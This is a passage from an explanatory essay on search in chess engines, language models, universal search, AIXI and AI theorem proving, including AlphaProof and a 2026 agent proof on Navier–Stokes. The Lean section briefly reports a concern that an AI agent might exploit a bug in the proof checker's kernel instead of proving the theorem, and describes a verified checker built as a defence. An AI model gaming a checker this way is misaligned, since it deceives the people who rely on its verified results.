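| Player | Positions a second | Positions in three minutes |
|---|---|---|
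| Kasparov | about 5 | about 900 |
| AlphaZero | 60,000 | about 11 million |
| Deep Blue | 126 million | about 23 billion |

The human figure is little better than a guess. Hamara and colleagues took it from an earlier paper about a chess program, not from an experiment on Kasparov. Players can report only the positions they are aware of considering, and studies of complex positions show that this number can vary tenfold from one problem to another. DeepMind's chart shows a grandmaster considering hundreds of moves per decision, which is consistent with the table but no more precise.

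On these figures, AlphaZero examines 12,000 times as many positions as Kasparov, and Deep Blue examines 2,100 times as many as AlphaZero. AlphaZero is therefore proportionally closer to Deep Blue than to Kasparov. If people really consider 50 positions a second, AlphaZero is closer to them than to Deep Blue, but it still examines more than a thousand times as many positions as they do.

AlphaZero also needed far more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime. The comparison somewhat overstates how efficiently people learn from their own games, because they also learn from books, coaches and other players' games.

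People and programs also make different kinds of mistakes. A program like Deep Blue examines everything within a few plies but can be badly wrong about what lies beyond, as in the horizon effect. A person can miss something immediate, as Kramnik did against Deep Fritz. Recognition can also cause mistakes. Campitelli and colleagues describe experiments in which strong players sometimes chose a familiar-looking move over a better one, though they could often resist doing so. The networks that play without search make somewhat similar errors, including an occasional missed mate in one.

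Human players make many more mistakes when they run short of time. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured this on Lichess. When players had more than half their starting time left, their average move was 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) worse than Stockfish's choice. When they had less than 5% left, it was 136 centipawns worse, and their average time per move had fallen from 4.5 seconds to 1.2.

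Positions late in a game may also be harder, so the researchers trained a network to imitate human moves with the clock as one of its inputs. In positions where people were desperately short of time, they blundered 11.6% of the time and the network 11.4%. When the researchers gave the network the same positions but set the clock input to show plenty of time, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%. This suggests that time pressure causes a good part of the extra blunders, although the experiment changed the clock only for the network, not for people.

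### How often programs choose the human move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, took positions from Lichess games between players of similar rating and counted how often a program chose the move the person had played. They made nine test sets, for ratings from 1100 to 1900, with roughly 500,000 positions in each. They left out the first ten plies, which players have often memorized, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

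Stockfish, still using its handwritten evaluation, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on how deep the researchers let it search. Leela's strongest version reached 46%. The researchers then built Maia, which used the same type of network as AlphaZero but learned from human games. They trained nine versions to predict a person's next move, each on 12 million games by players in one rating band.

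| Program | Match with players rated 1100 | Match with players rated 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 plies | about 36% | 41% |
| Leela, a version below full strength | 40% | 40% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 46% | 53% |

Each version of Maia was best at predicting the moves of players rated close to those it had learned from. The version trained on players rated 1100 was most accurate for players rated 1200, predicting 50.8% of their moves, and the version trained on players rated 1500 was most accurate for those rated 1700, predicting 52.2%.

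Weakening Stockfish did not have this effect. Websites often limit a program's search to make it beatable. The weakened program loses about as often as a weak player does, but it makes different mistakes. Every version of Stockfish, however shallow its search, matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak ones. Of these versions, the one that searched 15 plies best predicted the moves of even fairly weak players, whom it would have beaten easily.

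Later programs that imitate human players match more of their moves. Monroe and colleagues reported in 2026 that Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves in 884,049 blitz positions, compared with 51.6% for the original Maia. Buffett (2026), in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, compared Maia-3 with Buffett's own Chessbook-1 and with Allie 2.0, which is about 70 times the size of Maia-3. The test used 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026, after the training data for all three networks ended.

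| Player's rating | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 | Chessbook-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600–1000 | 48.1% | 48.5% | 46.9% |
| 1000–1400 | 53.6% | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| 1400–1800 | 55.5% | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| 1800–2200 | 59.2% | 59.8% | 59.1% |
| 2200–2400 | 60.6% | 60.8% | 61.3% |
| 2400–2600 | 61.6% | 61.7% | 61.6% |
| Above 2600 | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.5% |

The three are nearly tied, and only the difference in the lowest band is too large to be easily explained by chance. On 30,000 positions from games at all speeds, Allie 2.0 led by about a point in most bands. Buffett had an interest in the outcome, but Chessbook-1 didn't come first in the comparison. A version of Stockfish limited to the player's rating matched only 24% to 40% of moves.

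No program could predict every human move, because two people of the same rating often play differently in the same position. The highest possible accuracy is above 57%, but it isn't clear by how much. Strong players are easier to predict than weak ones, probably because there are fewer good moves than bad ones and strong players find the good ones more often.

### The same network, trained to win or to imitate

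McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that Leela can go from random moves to superhuman play in 12 million games against itself. Each version of Maia learned from the same number of human games, using much the same kind of network, and came to play like an amateur. Monroe and colleagues repeated the contrast with a newer design, training one network, Maia-3, on human blitz games and another, which strengthened Leela, on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The two networks differ in size, and Maia-3 also takes the players' ratings as input, but the training target accounts for most of the difference in how they play.

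Maia plays more like a human than Leela does, but not because its network is more like a brain. Human-like play therefore doesn't show that a program has human-like wiring. A network that plays inhuman moves may also have a design that is suited to human ones.

Human-like moves don't imply a human method. People look ahead, but Maia chooses moves without search. Adding even a small search lowered the share of human moves it matched by 5 to 10 percentage points, probably because ordinary tree search finds good moves that amateurs miss. The first version of Allie, described in *Human-Aligned Chess With a Bit of Search*, searched longer in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. According to Monroe and colleagues, this barely changed the share of human moves it matched, from 55.7% to 55.9%. But in games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from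 theirs by only 49 Elo points on average, much less than without search.

A program can be good at predicting single moves without playing as well as a person. Buffett points out that a program could choose the right move 95% of the time and still lose every game against a competent opponent, because it would blunder about twice in 40 moves. Looking ahead is one way for both programs and people to catch these blunders.

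Networks like Maia-3 may do something comparable internally. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that raising Maia-3's skill setting gives later layers of the network a larger part in its choice of move, and likens this to the way human planning deepens with expertise. But a layer does not correspond to a ply, and greater use of later layers could just as easily mean that the network is recognising subtler patterns as that it is looking further ahead.

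## General-purpose language models at the chessboard

Engineers built every program discussed so far to play board games, and most can do nothing else. Language models are the most general AI systems of 2026, and they presumably learned most of their chess from the games and chess writing in their training text. The best of them play about as well as a strong club player and still occasionally attempt an illegal move, which suggests that general ability does not by itself produce superb chess.

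### Ratings from full games

On one public leaderboard, language models play whole games against each other and against chess programs with well-established Lichess ratings. The model receives the position, the moves so far and its own earlier reasoning, and replies with a single move. If the move is illegal, the model gets another try, but a second illegal move loses the game. The table shows some of the ratings in November 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

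| Player | Rating | 95% range | Games | Legal at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos, a chess program that searches | 2357 | fixed | 64 | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973–2384 | 18 | 99.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Maia, trained on players rated 1900 | 1816 | fixed | 262 | 100% |
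| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1643 | 1545–1741 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 501 | 359–643 | 55 | 96.8% |
| Random legal moves | 400 | fixed | 2,003 | 100% |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating of the language models, but that rating is based on only 13 games, and its range covers more than 400 points. At its highest setting, the model had played one game and lost. GPT-6 Astra's rating is more certain because it had played 61 games. Astra's moves were legal 99.5% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would attempt an illegal move in nearly one in five 40-move games, which would be unusual for a human player of that strength.

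These ratings show a big advance. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* describes early tests in which language models could not win a game against a program that picked legal moves at random. Under the Elo formula, Gemini 4 Carbon should score about 92% against the version of Maia in the table, which plays like a decent amateur.

In the same early tests, models seemed to play even worse when the prompt told them to weigh their options first. Much of their strength now comes from written reasoning. On the leaderboard, Gemini 3 Flash was rated 328 at its minimal reasoning setting and 1866 at medium. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra does poorly on chess puzzles when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Leela's networks, by contrast, solve most puzzles in a single pass.

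A model's general ability is a poor guide to its chess rating. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which dates from September 2023 and does no reasoning, was rated more than 1,100 points above GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The older model was designed to continue a text, and its training text probably included a great many records of chess games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Yet a few hundred thousand people could probably play competitive games of chess against it.

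### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has such different ratings

In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) rated GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071, 484 points above its leaderboard rating of 1587. They had each model play four games against each of eight chess programs rated from 1978 to 2865. A player rated 2071 should score about 7.5 points in those 32 games, and a player rated 1587 about one. Each estimate is uncertain by at least 170 points either way, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

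A general difference between the two scales is also unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro got nearly the same rating on both, 2201 and 2178. But OpenAI's models got different ratings in the two tests. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same series as Sol, was rated 1822 in one and 735 in the other.

The best explanation is probably how much reasoning the models did. Bhaskar and colleagues' prompt asked for a detailed analysis of the position, with candidate moves and a main line, and they report that a game by Sol often cost more than $15. The leaderboard asks only for a move, and Sol's games there at the same setting cost an average of at least $1.20. Some of the usage data are missing, so the true average is higher by an unknown amount. Luna's leaderboard rating rose from 735 to 1585 when its reasoning setting went up by one step, so the amount of reasoning does seem to affect how well these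 models play.

Forfeits explain a little more. If Sol attempts an illegal move 1.3% of the time, it will make two such attempts, and so forfeit, in about one 40-move game in ten. A test that changed only the prompt would settle the question.

Ratings differ between leaderboards. In April 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* (The Aggregate Digest, 2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro first on another chess leaderboard, with a rating of 1874.

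Specialised programs are far ahead of Sol, whichever of its ratings one uses. On Bhaskar and colleagues' scale, Stockfish rated 2085 when limited to examining 100 positions per move, which was enough to match Sol. With 3,000 positions, which an ordinary computer examines in about a thousandth of a second, it rated 2838.

### Chess puzzles nobody has seen before

Chess games and puzzles are all over the internet, so a language model's training text might contain the answer to a puzzle. To avoid this, the research group Epoch AI built *Chess Puzzles* (2025) from 100 positions in games that a program generated for the test. Each side's first six moves are random, and Stockfish plays the rest at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then looks for positions where exactly one move is best and the weakened player missed it. The program discards positions where the best move takes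 an undefended piece or takes a valuable piece with a less valuable one. Every five games yield about one usable puzzle.

A model gets the position as a line of text and may write up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) before it submits a move. It scores only if the move is correct.

Epoch AI also gave puzzles to five people, who worked alone and without a chess program.

| Player's rating | Correct | Average time per puzzle |
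|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 | 2.0 minutes |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 | 3.2 minutes |
| 2035 | 15 of 20 | not reported |
| 2000 (online rating) | 8 of 20 | 6.8 minutes |
| 1700 | 9 of 19 | 6.5 minutes |

When Epoch AI published the test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first of 55 models with 64%, according to The Aggregate Digest. Epoch AI released a second version of the test in October and retested the models on it. It says the new scores are broadly similar to the old ones but not exactly comparable.

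That puts Sol somewhere among the human players, but it is hard to be more precise. A score of 15 out of 20 could reflect a true success rate from about 53% to 89%. The people also had somewhat harder puzzles, since the models scored on average 5.4 percentage points lower on those puzzles than on the full set.

A model can match good players at hard puzzles and still lose to a Stockfish that examines a few hundred positions, because a game requires about 40 good moves in a row and a puzzle only one. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a model's first choice as a mistake if it cut the chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. In 1,000 positions from ordinary human games, Sol made a mistake 13.2% of the time. At that rate it would make about five mistakes in a 40-move game, and any decent chess program will exploit the first of them.

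### Search trees in written reasoning

A reasoning model works through a position in words before it moves, and the words often look like search, such as "if I go here, the opponent has to block there, and then I can play here." In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models are really searching. They used the four-in-a-row game that van Opheusden and colleagues had used to measure how far ahead people plan. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorized good moves.

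Chen and colleagues ran a tournament in which each pair of 27 models played four games. They could analyse the reasoning of only 14, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release summaries instead of the full text. That left 9,696 pieces of reasoning, one for each turn. They used another language model, GPT-5, to convert each piece into a game tree, with a branch for each candidate move and further branches for the expected replies.

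A person did the same by hand for 140 of the texts. The two versions of the tree had the same greatest depth in 98.6% of cases and were identical in 75%. Those that differed usually did so by a single move.

The models' trees were shallow. The deepest line on a typical turn averaged 1.8 plies, ranging from 1 to 3.5 depending on the model, whereas Van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated 4 to 6 plies for people. Models with bigger trees won more games, but the advantage came from considering more first moves. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for the number of first moves, looking further ahead made no measurable difference to the win rate.

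They then tried to predict each move from its tree with two rules. One applied minimax to the whole tree. The other scored only the position immediately after each candidate move. The second rule predicted the moves better for every model they fitted. On turns where only one rule was right, the second was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found the reverse for people.

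Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and had each choose again from the edited text, because a good prediction doesn't prove that the models' deeper lines have no effect on their choices.

| What the model could still read | How often its move changed |
|---|---|
| Everything except the final decision | 0–2.1% |
| The same, without any analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
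| The same, with the first-ply analysis of that move put back | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, with the deeper analysis put back too | 2.1–3.7% |

The written reasoning affects the move. Deleting the analysis of the chosen move often changed the choice, while deleting the longest analysis of some other move almost never did. But the first ply of the deleted analysis was enough to restore nearly all of the original choices.

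This last step may have a gap. A model may look several plies ahead, conclude that a move is strong and record this in a sentence that mentions only the move. Putting that sentence back would also put back the result of the deeper look. This would not explain why the short-sighted rule predicted moves better in the first place, so the conclusion probably holds for these models. They were mostly from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The comparison with people also needs care, because the researchers could read the models' trees but had to infer the people's from their moves.

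Collins and colleagues found that people look only about one move ahead in a game they have never played. Language models playing four-in-a-row are in a similar position and seem to make similar choices. But people plan further ahead as they gain experience, and they think more when thinking is likely to help. The models used computation to write out deeper lines, then made almost no use of them. Sandmann and colleagues saw something comparable inside one of Leela's networks, which sometimes found the right move and then discarded it.

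### QUEEN, a language model that reads a chess network

Bhaskar and colleagues rated the leading language models to compare them with their own model, QUEEN. QUEEN has only about 4 billion weights, but it explains its moves in English and plays at 2697 on their scale, close to the median grandmaster's Lichess blitz rating of 2730.

QUEEN joins two existing networks with new connections. The first is a Leela transformer with 240 million weights, which takes a chess position as input and produces a list of numbers for each square. The second is SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model that had little or no training in chess. The connections let the language model use numbers from every layer of Leela's network each time it produces a word, so it has access to much more than Leela's final choice of move.

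At first the language model could not interpret these numbers, so the researchers trained the connections on questions whose answers a program could check, such as which pieces stand on the g-file or which moves would give check. Later questions were about the position after up to eight more moves. By the end, the model answered 96% of the hardest type of question correctly.

The researchers next trained the model on examples of good explanations. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote analyses of 15,000 positions for $652, and the researchers kept about 8,600 after removing those that recommended an illegal or bad move. After training on these, the model had a rating of 1782.

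The remaining improvement came from search, adapted to text. In each round, the current model took a position, named three promising moves and wrote an analysis of the position after each one. Suppose it judged those positions to be worth +1.0, +0.2 and −0.5 pawns to the opponent. The third move would be best, because it leaves the opponent worst off. Another language model merged the three analyses into one explanation of the original position, which recommended that move and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The researchers then trained the model to write this merged explanation without analysing the three positions separately.

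This is AlphaZero's training cycle carried out in prose, because QUEEN learns to write down the result of a search that used QUEEN. Over seven rounds of 150,000 to 285,000 examples each, its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, increasing in every round except one.

QUEEN had much more help than AlphaZero, though. Stockfish supplied a move whenever all three of the model's suggestions were bad, filtered out explanations that made the play worse and corrected the numerical evaluations. Like the networks described earlier that play without search, QUEEN also relied on search done in advance, in its own analyses, by Stockfish and in the training of Leela's network.

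### How much of QUEEN's strength is Leela's?

Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo Once Its Chess Engine* (2026) argues that QUEEN is a language model that has learned to put an engine's judgment into words. It points out that Leela's network rates 2987 alone, 290 points higher than with the language model added, and that the language model rates 514 without Leela.

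The rating of 514 is less informative than it looks. It comes from a separate version of QUEEN that the researchers trained to read the position as a list of pieces, not from the finished model with Leela removed. They tested this version before any of the seven rounds, at the stage where the full model rated 1782, and it lost all 32 games. C1-4B, a chess-trained language model of similar size, also lost all 32 and was rated 514, so the method seems to assign that rating to any player that loses every game.

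The early version with Leela avoided a mistake on its first move in 73.9% of puzzles, compared with 9.7% for the version without Leela. A third version had Leela but skipped the training questions, and it managed only 1.3%, so the chess network was no use to a language model that hadn't learned to read it.

Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether QUEEN just copies Leela's move and makes up a reason afterwards. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value, QUEEN chose Leela's top-ranked move only 46.2% of the time, so it isn't simply copying. The result is weaker evidence about positions with a single good move, which decide most games and in which two strong players would agree anyway.

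QUEEN's explanations are weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol rated them 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts and rated its own explanations 3.61. One of QUEEN's sample analyses describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. The move recommended there may well be sound, but an explanation containing such an error is unlikely to be a faithful account of how the network found the move.

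### Playing chess and writing a program that plays it

Deep Blue and its successors had already shown that strong chess does not require general ability. Language models provide evidence that general ability does not guarantee strong chess either. A model can be good enough to help with open problems in mathematics and still lose to a program that only plays chess, on a computer that costs far less to run.

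The evidence is somewhat weaker than that contrast suggests. Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Astra play better than the great majority of people who know the rules, so general training seems to produce some skill at chess. Their developers also have little reason to train them hard for it. A system rated 2000 could still be called general AI, at least by Shane Legg's minimal standard, which requires it to do what people can typically do. The illegal moves are a better objection, because an ordinary club player rarely makes one, and a team looking for gaps between the system and a typical person would count them.

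All these tests require the model to find the move itself, whereas a person who wants the best move in a position runs Stockfish. A language model that can use a computer could do the same, and one that writes software well should be able to write a chess program if none is available. The program would need a list of legal moves, an evaluation function like Shannon's and minimax with alpha-beta pruning. Textbooks have described all three for decades. A homemade program would judge positions much more crudely than Stockfish does, but it could partly compensate by examining a million positions, where Stockfish needed a hundred to match GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Greenblatt's work on visual puzzles similarly divided the work between a language model and the programs it wrote.

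A general AI could be poor at search and still benefit from it by writing a search program, much as people do. This works best where the rules are exact, as in chess, because the program can then compute the position after any move and detect a win. Without such rules, the AI would first have to work out what to search through and how to recognise a good result.

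## Search outside games: universal search and machine proof

Chess gives a program exact rules, a sure way to compute the position after any move, a short list of legal moves and a result that nobody can dispute. Few problems outside games offer all four. The table compares chess with opening a restaurant and with proving a theorem in a formal language, the area outside games where search has done best.

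| | Chess | Opening a restaurant | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact | Partly unwritten, and they change | Exact |
| Trying out a step | The program computes the next position | The owner guesses how customers will react, or pays to find out | A checker computes what is left to prove |
| Possible steps | About 35 | No complete list exists | Infinitely many |
| Result | Win, loss or draw | Profit or loss, years later and partly by luck | A complete proof or none |

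Where nobody can list the possible steps, a neural network can suggest some, as a policy network does in chess. A network can also learn to predict what a step will lead to. DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero announced in 2019, searched using a simulator it had learned from play, rather than the rules of the game, and still matched AlphaZero at chess. But errors build up over a long plan. If a learned simulator predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, only about 37% of its 100-step predictions will be entirely correct.

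### Trying every program

The most general kind of brute force searches through computer programs instead of moves. In 1973 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin described universal search, a method for solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check. Factoring a huge number is one example, because multiplying two candidate factors quickly shows whether they are right. The method runs every possible program and checks its output.

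Levin's method runs programs in rounds, because some programs never stop and would keep later ones from running if each had to finish before the next began. In round k, each program of ℓ bits gets 2^(k−ℓ) steps, provided ℓ is no more than k. In round 10, a 3-bit program gets 128 steps and a 10-bit program gets one. Each program's allowance doubles from one round to the next. The programs use a code in which no program is the beginning of another, so round k takes at most 2^k steps in total.

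Suppose some program of ℓ bits would solve the problem in t steps, including the check. Universal search will finish it in the first round where 2^(k−ℓ) is at least t. Adding up all the rounds so far gives a total of less than

4 · 2^ℓ · t

steps. The method never needs to know which program is the good one, and the overhead does not grow with the size of the problem. If a fast program for factoring exists, universal search factors large numbers just as fast, apart from a constant factor.

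Universal search is slow because of its constant factor, which is 2^ℓ for a program of ℓ bits. The factor is about a million for a 20-bit program and about 10³⁰ for a 100-bit program, which is as long as 12 or 13 characters of ordinary text. If a 100-bit program could solve the problem in a microsecond, universal search would need about 4 × 10¹⁶ years to find it, nearly three million times the age of the universe. Useful programs are usually much longer. At 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte, the factor is about 10³⁰¹⁰.

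The computer scientist Marcus Hutter showed in 2002 how to reduce the factor to 5. His algorithm searches for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem and runs within a certain time, and it spends most of its time running the fastest program for which it has found such a proof. Finding the proof adds a one-off delay, but that delay is astronomically long.

A better language for writing the programs helps more. If the language has a short command for sorting a list, every program that needs to sort gets shorter, and each bit saved halves the search. In 2004 Jürgen Schmidhuber used this idea in a version of universal search that could reuse its earlier solutions. After practising on a simpler task, it found a general program for the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The program could solve the puzzle with 30 discs, which takes over a billion moves. The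 search was feasible only because the program was short and reused code from the simpler task.

### AIXI, term by term

Universal search needs someone to state the problem and supply a check. Hutter's AIXI, which dates from 2000, is a definition of what an agent should do when it doesn't even know the rules of the world it is in. In each cycle the agent takes an action a, then receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. In cycle k it chooses

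aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ, rₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ, rₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q fits) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program for a fixed general-purpose computer and is one hypothesis about how the world works. A program fits if, given the agent's actions, it outputs exactly the observations and rewards in the sequence being considered. These include the observations and rewards the agent has already received, so a program that gets the past wrong is excluded.

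The weight 2^(−ℓ(q)) makes shorter programs count for more, by the same rule Levin used to divide time among programs. A 10-bit program has twice the weight of an 11-bit one. This is a precise version of the old advice to prefer simple explanations.

The sum in square brackets is the total reward from now until cycle m, the last one the agent considers. The rest of the formula is a game tree. At its own turns the agent takes the maximum, as in minimax. At the world's turns it takes a weighted sum over everything that might happen, because the world isn't necessarily an opponent trying to minimise the reward. "Arg max" means that the formula returns the best action, not its value.

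If one cycle is left and only two programs fit the past, of 3 and 5 bits, their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 80% and 20% of the total. Suppose that action A earns a reward of 1 and action B earns nothing under the shorter program, while A earns nothing and B earns 5 under the longer one. The expected reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for B, so AIXI chooses B, even though the shorter program favours A.

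No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. To evaluate the last sum, the agent has to know which programs fit. A program that hasn't produced anything yet might produce the right output after another trillion steps, or might run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. A computer could run that version, but it needs about t · 2^l steps for each action, so with 100-bit programs the work is again multiplied by about 10³⁰.

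Joel Veness, Hutter, David Silver (who later led the work on AlphaZero) and two colleagues built a practical approximation in 2011. They replaced the set of all programs with a family of simple predictors that use only the most recent part of the history, and the full game tree with a Monte Carlo tree search. The same program learned tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker and several small mazes without being given the rules of any of them. It also learned to play passably in a version of Pac-Man that showed it only what was nearby. The program demonstrated real generality, but on a very small scale and only in tasks far simpler than chess.

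So brute force is enough for general intelligence in principle, given unlimited computation and if one accepts total reward as the measure of success, and nothing in AIXI resembles a brain. But the argument has a weakness even in principle. AIXI weights possible worlds by the length of the programs that describe them, and that length depends on which general-purpose computer one picks. In 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter proved that a bad choice can give so much weight to worlds where leaving some fixed routine means zero reward forever that AIXI never leaves the routine, and so never gets the evidence that would change the weights.

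In practice, plain enumeration takes too much computation for anything but tiny programs. A search needs some way to find useful programs, plans or proofs with much less computation than their length suggests.

### A proof checker as the rules of the game

Mathematics is the field outside games where the rules can be made exact. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs that a computer can check. A proof in Lean starts with a goal, such as showing that a + b is even when a and b are even. Each step, called a tactic, changes the goal.

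1. Write a as 2m and b as 2n. The goal becomes to find a whole number k with 2m + 2n = 2k.
2. Propose k = m + n. The goal becomes 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
3. Apply a tactic for routine algebra. No goals remain, and the proof is complete.

The goal corresponds to a chess position, the tactic to a move, and an empty list of goals to checkmate. If a program proposes k = m at the second step, Lean accepts it, but the remaining goal, 2m + 2n = 2m, is false unless n is zero, so the move is legal but losing.

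The comparison with chess is imperfect. At the second step, the program could have proposed any expression for k, so it had no list of legal moves to run through. A chess program can also get a rough idea of who is winning by counting pieces, but a list of goals doesn't show how close a proof is to being finished.

Lean accepts a proof only after a small program called the kernel has checked it. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that Lean's developers strongly recommend also running several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. In 2026 AI models got very good at finding bugs, and some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a flaw in the kernel instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. But the number of bugs found spiked briefly, and Breitner responded by writing a checker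 called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, a precaution nobody had to take for the rules of chess.

### AlphaProof

DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to proving theorems in Lean. It attempted the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, according to Lean's timeline.

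AlphaZero could generate endless practice by playing itself, but mathematics has no opponent to supply new problems. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean, producing many versions of each and around 80 million formal statements in total. Many of the translations were wrong, but they could still serve as practice because AlphaProof tried both to prove and to disprove each statement.

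The network was a language model trained first on code and mathematical text, then on proofs people had written in Lean. Given a list of goals, it suggested tactics and estimated how many more steps the proof needed, so it served as both policy and value network. The tree search worked much as in AlphaZero, with two changes. Because the search couldn't list every tactic, it took a few suggestions from the network, and took more if it kept returning to the same goal. When a tactic split a goal into several parts, all of them needed proofs, so the search rated the split by its hardest part. The network then trained on the proofs the search found, and the cycle repeated with the improved network.

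For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trained during the contest. It generated many variations of each problem, such as special cases and simpler versions, and trained on those before returning to the original.

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five of the 609 human contestants solved. DeepMind's separate geometry program solved a fourth. Neither program solved the other two, which were both in combinatorics. The two programs scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. But people had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof took up to three days on a problem, while the contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

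### Long reasoning and many attempts

At the next year's olympiad, language models from OpenAI and DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Neither company described using anything like AlphaProof's tree of Lean goals.

These reasoning models improve by spending more test-time compute, and there are two main ways to do that. A model can write for longer, trying an approach, noticing an error and starting again. Developers encourage this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Or a system can run many attempts side by side. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

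1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 500 give more than 99%. In practice, the attempts share the same weaknesses, so the gain is smaller. Extra attempts also help only if something can identify the correct one, as the proof checker Lean can for formal proofs. Without a checker, a system can take the most common answer, but this fails whenever the model's most common answer is wrong.

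Finding proofs with a trained model is closely related to universal search. If a model finds a proof once in every thousand attempts on average, it needs about as many attempts as Levin's method would need to find a 10-bit program, even though the proof itself may run to a hundred pages. Training makes useful candidates quicker to find, as Schmidhuber's reused solutions did on a small scale.

Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. Trying many lines of reasoning and keeping the best is guided search in a broad sense. Explicit search is narrower and requires a separate program that tracks the options, decides which to expand and compares the results, as in AlphaZero and AlphaProof. Written reasoning can look like search but work differently, as when language models playing board games wrote out long lines of play and then made little use of them.

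### What is known about the results of 2026

In 2026 AI systems settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. With one partial exception, their makers have said little about how the systems did it.

The exception is OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid.

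On 1 September, OpenAI launched groups of agents running on an unreleased language model. The agents could run code, read stored web pages and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to settle an easier question about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the easier result to start from. It later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and share them with the others. A group of roughly 10,000 agents produced the proof about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

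Broadly, this is a search. Different groups explored different branches, and effort moved to the branch with good early results, much as AlphaZero gives more visits to a promising move. But people at OpenAI decided to shift the agents, and the company mentions no program that kept a tree of partial proofs. It is unknown how much explicit search there was, if any.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, far too few for brute force. Even if a proof needed only 10,000 tokens and each token were a choice between just two, there would be 10³⁰¹⁰ candidates, and 130 billion tokens would cover only 13 million of them. Nearly all the narrowing of the search must have come from what the model had learned.

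The effort was still very large by ordinary standards. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million.

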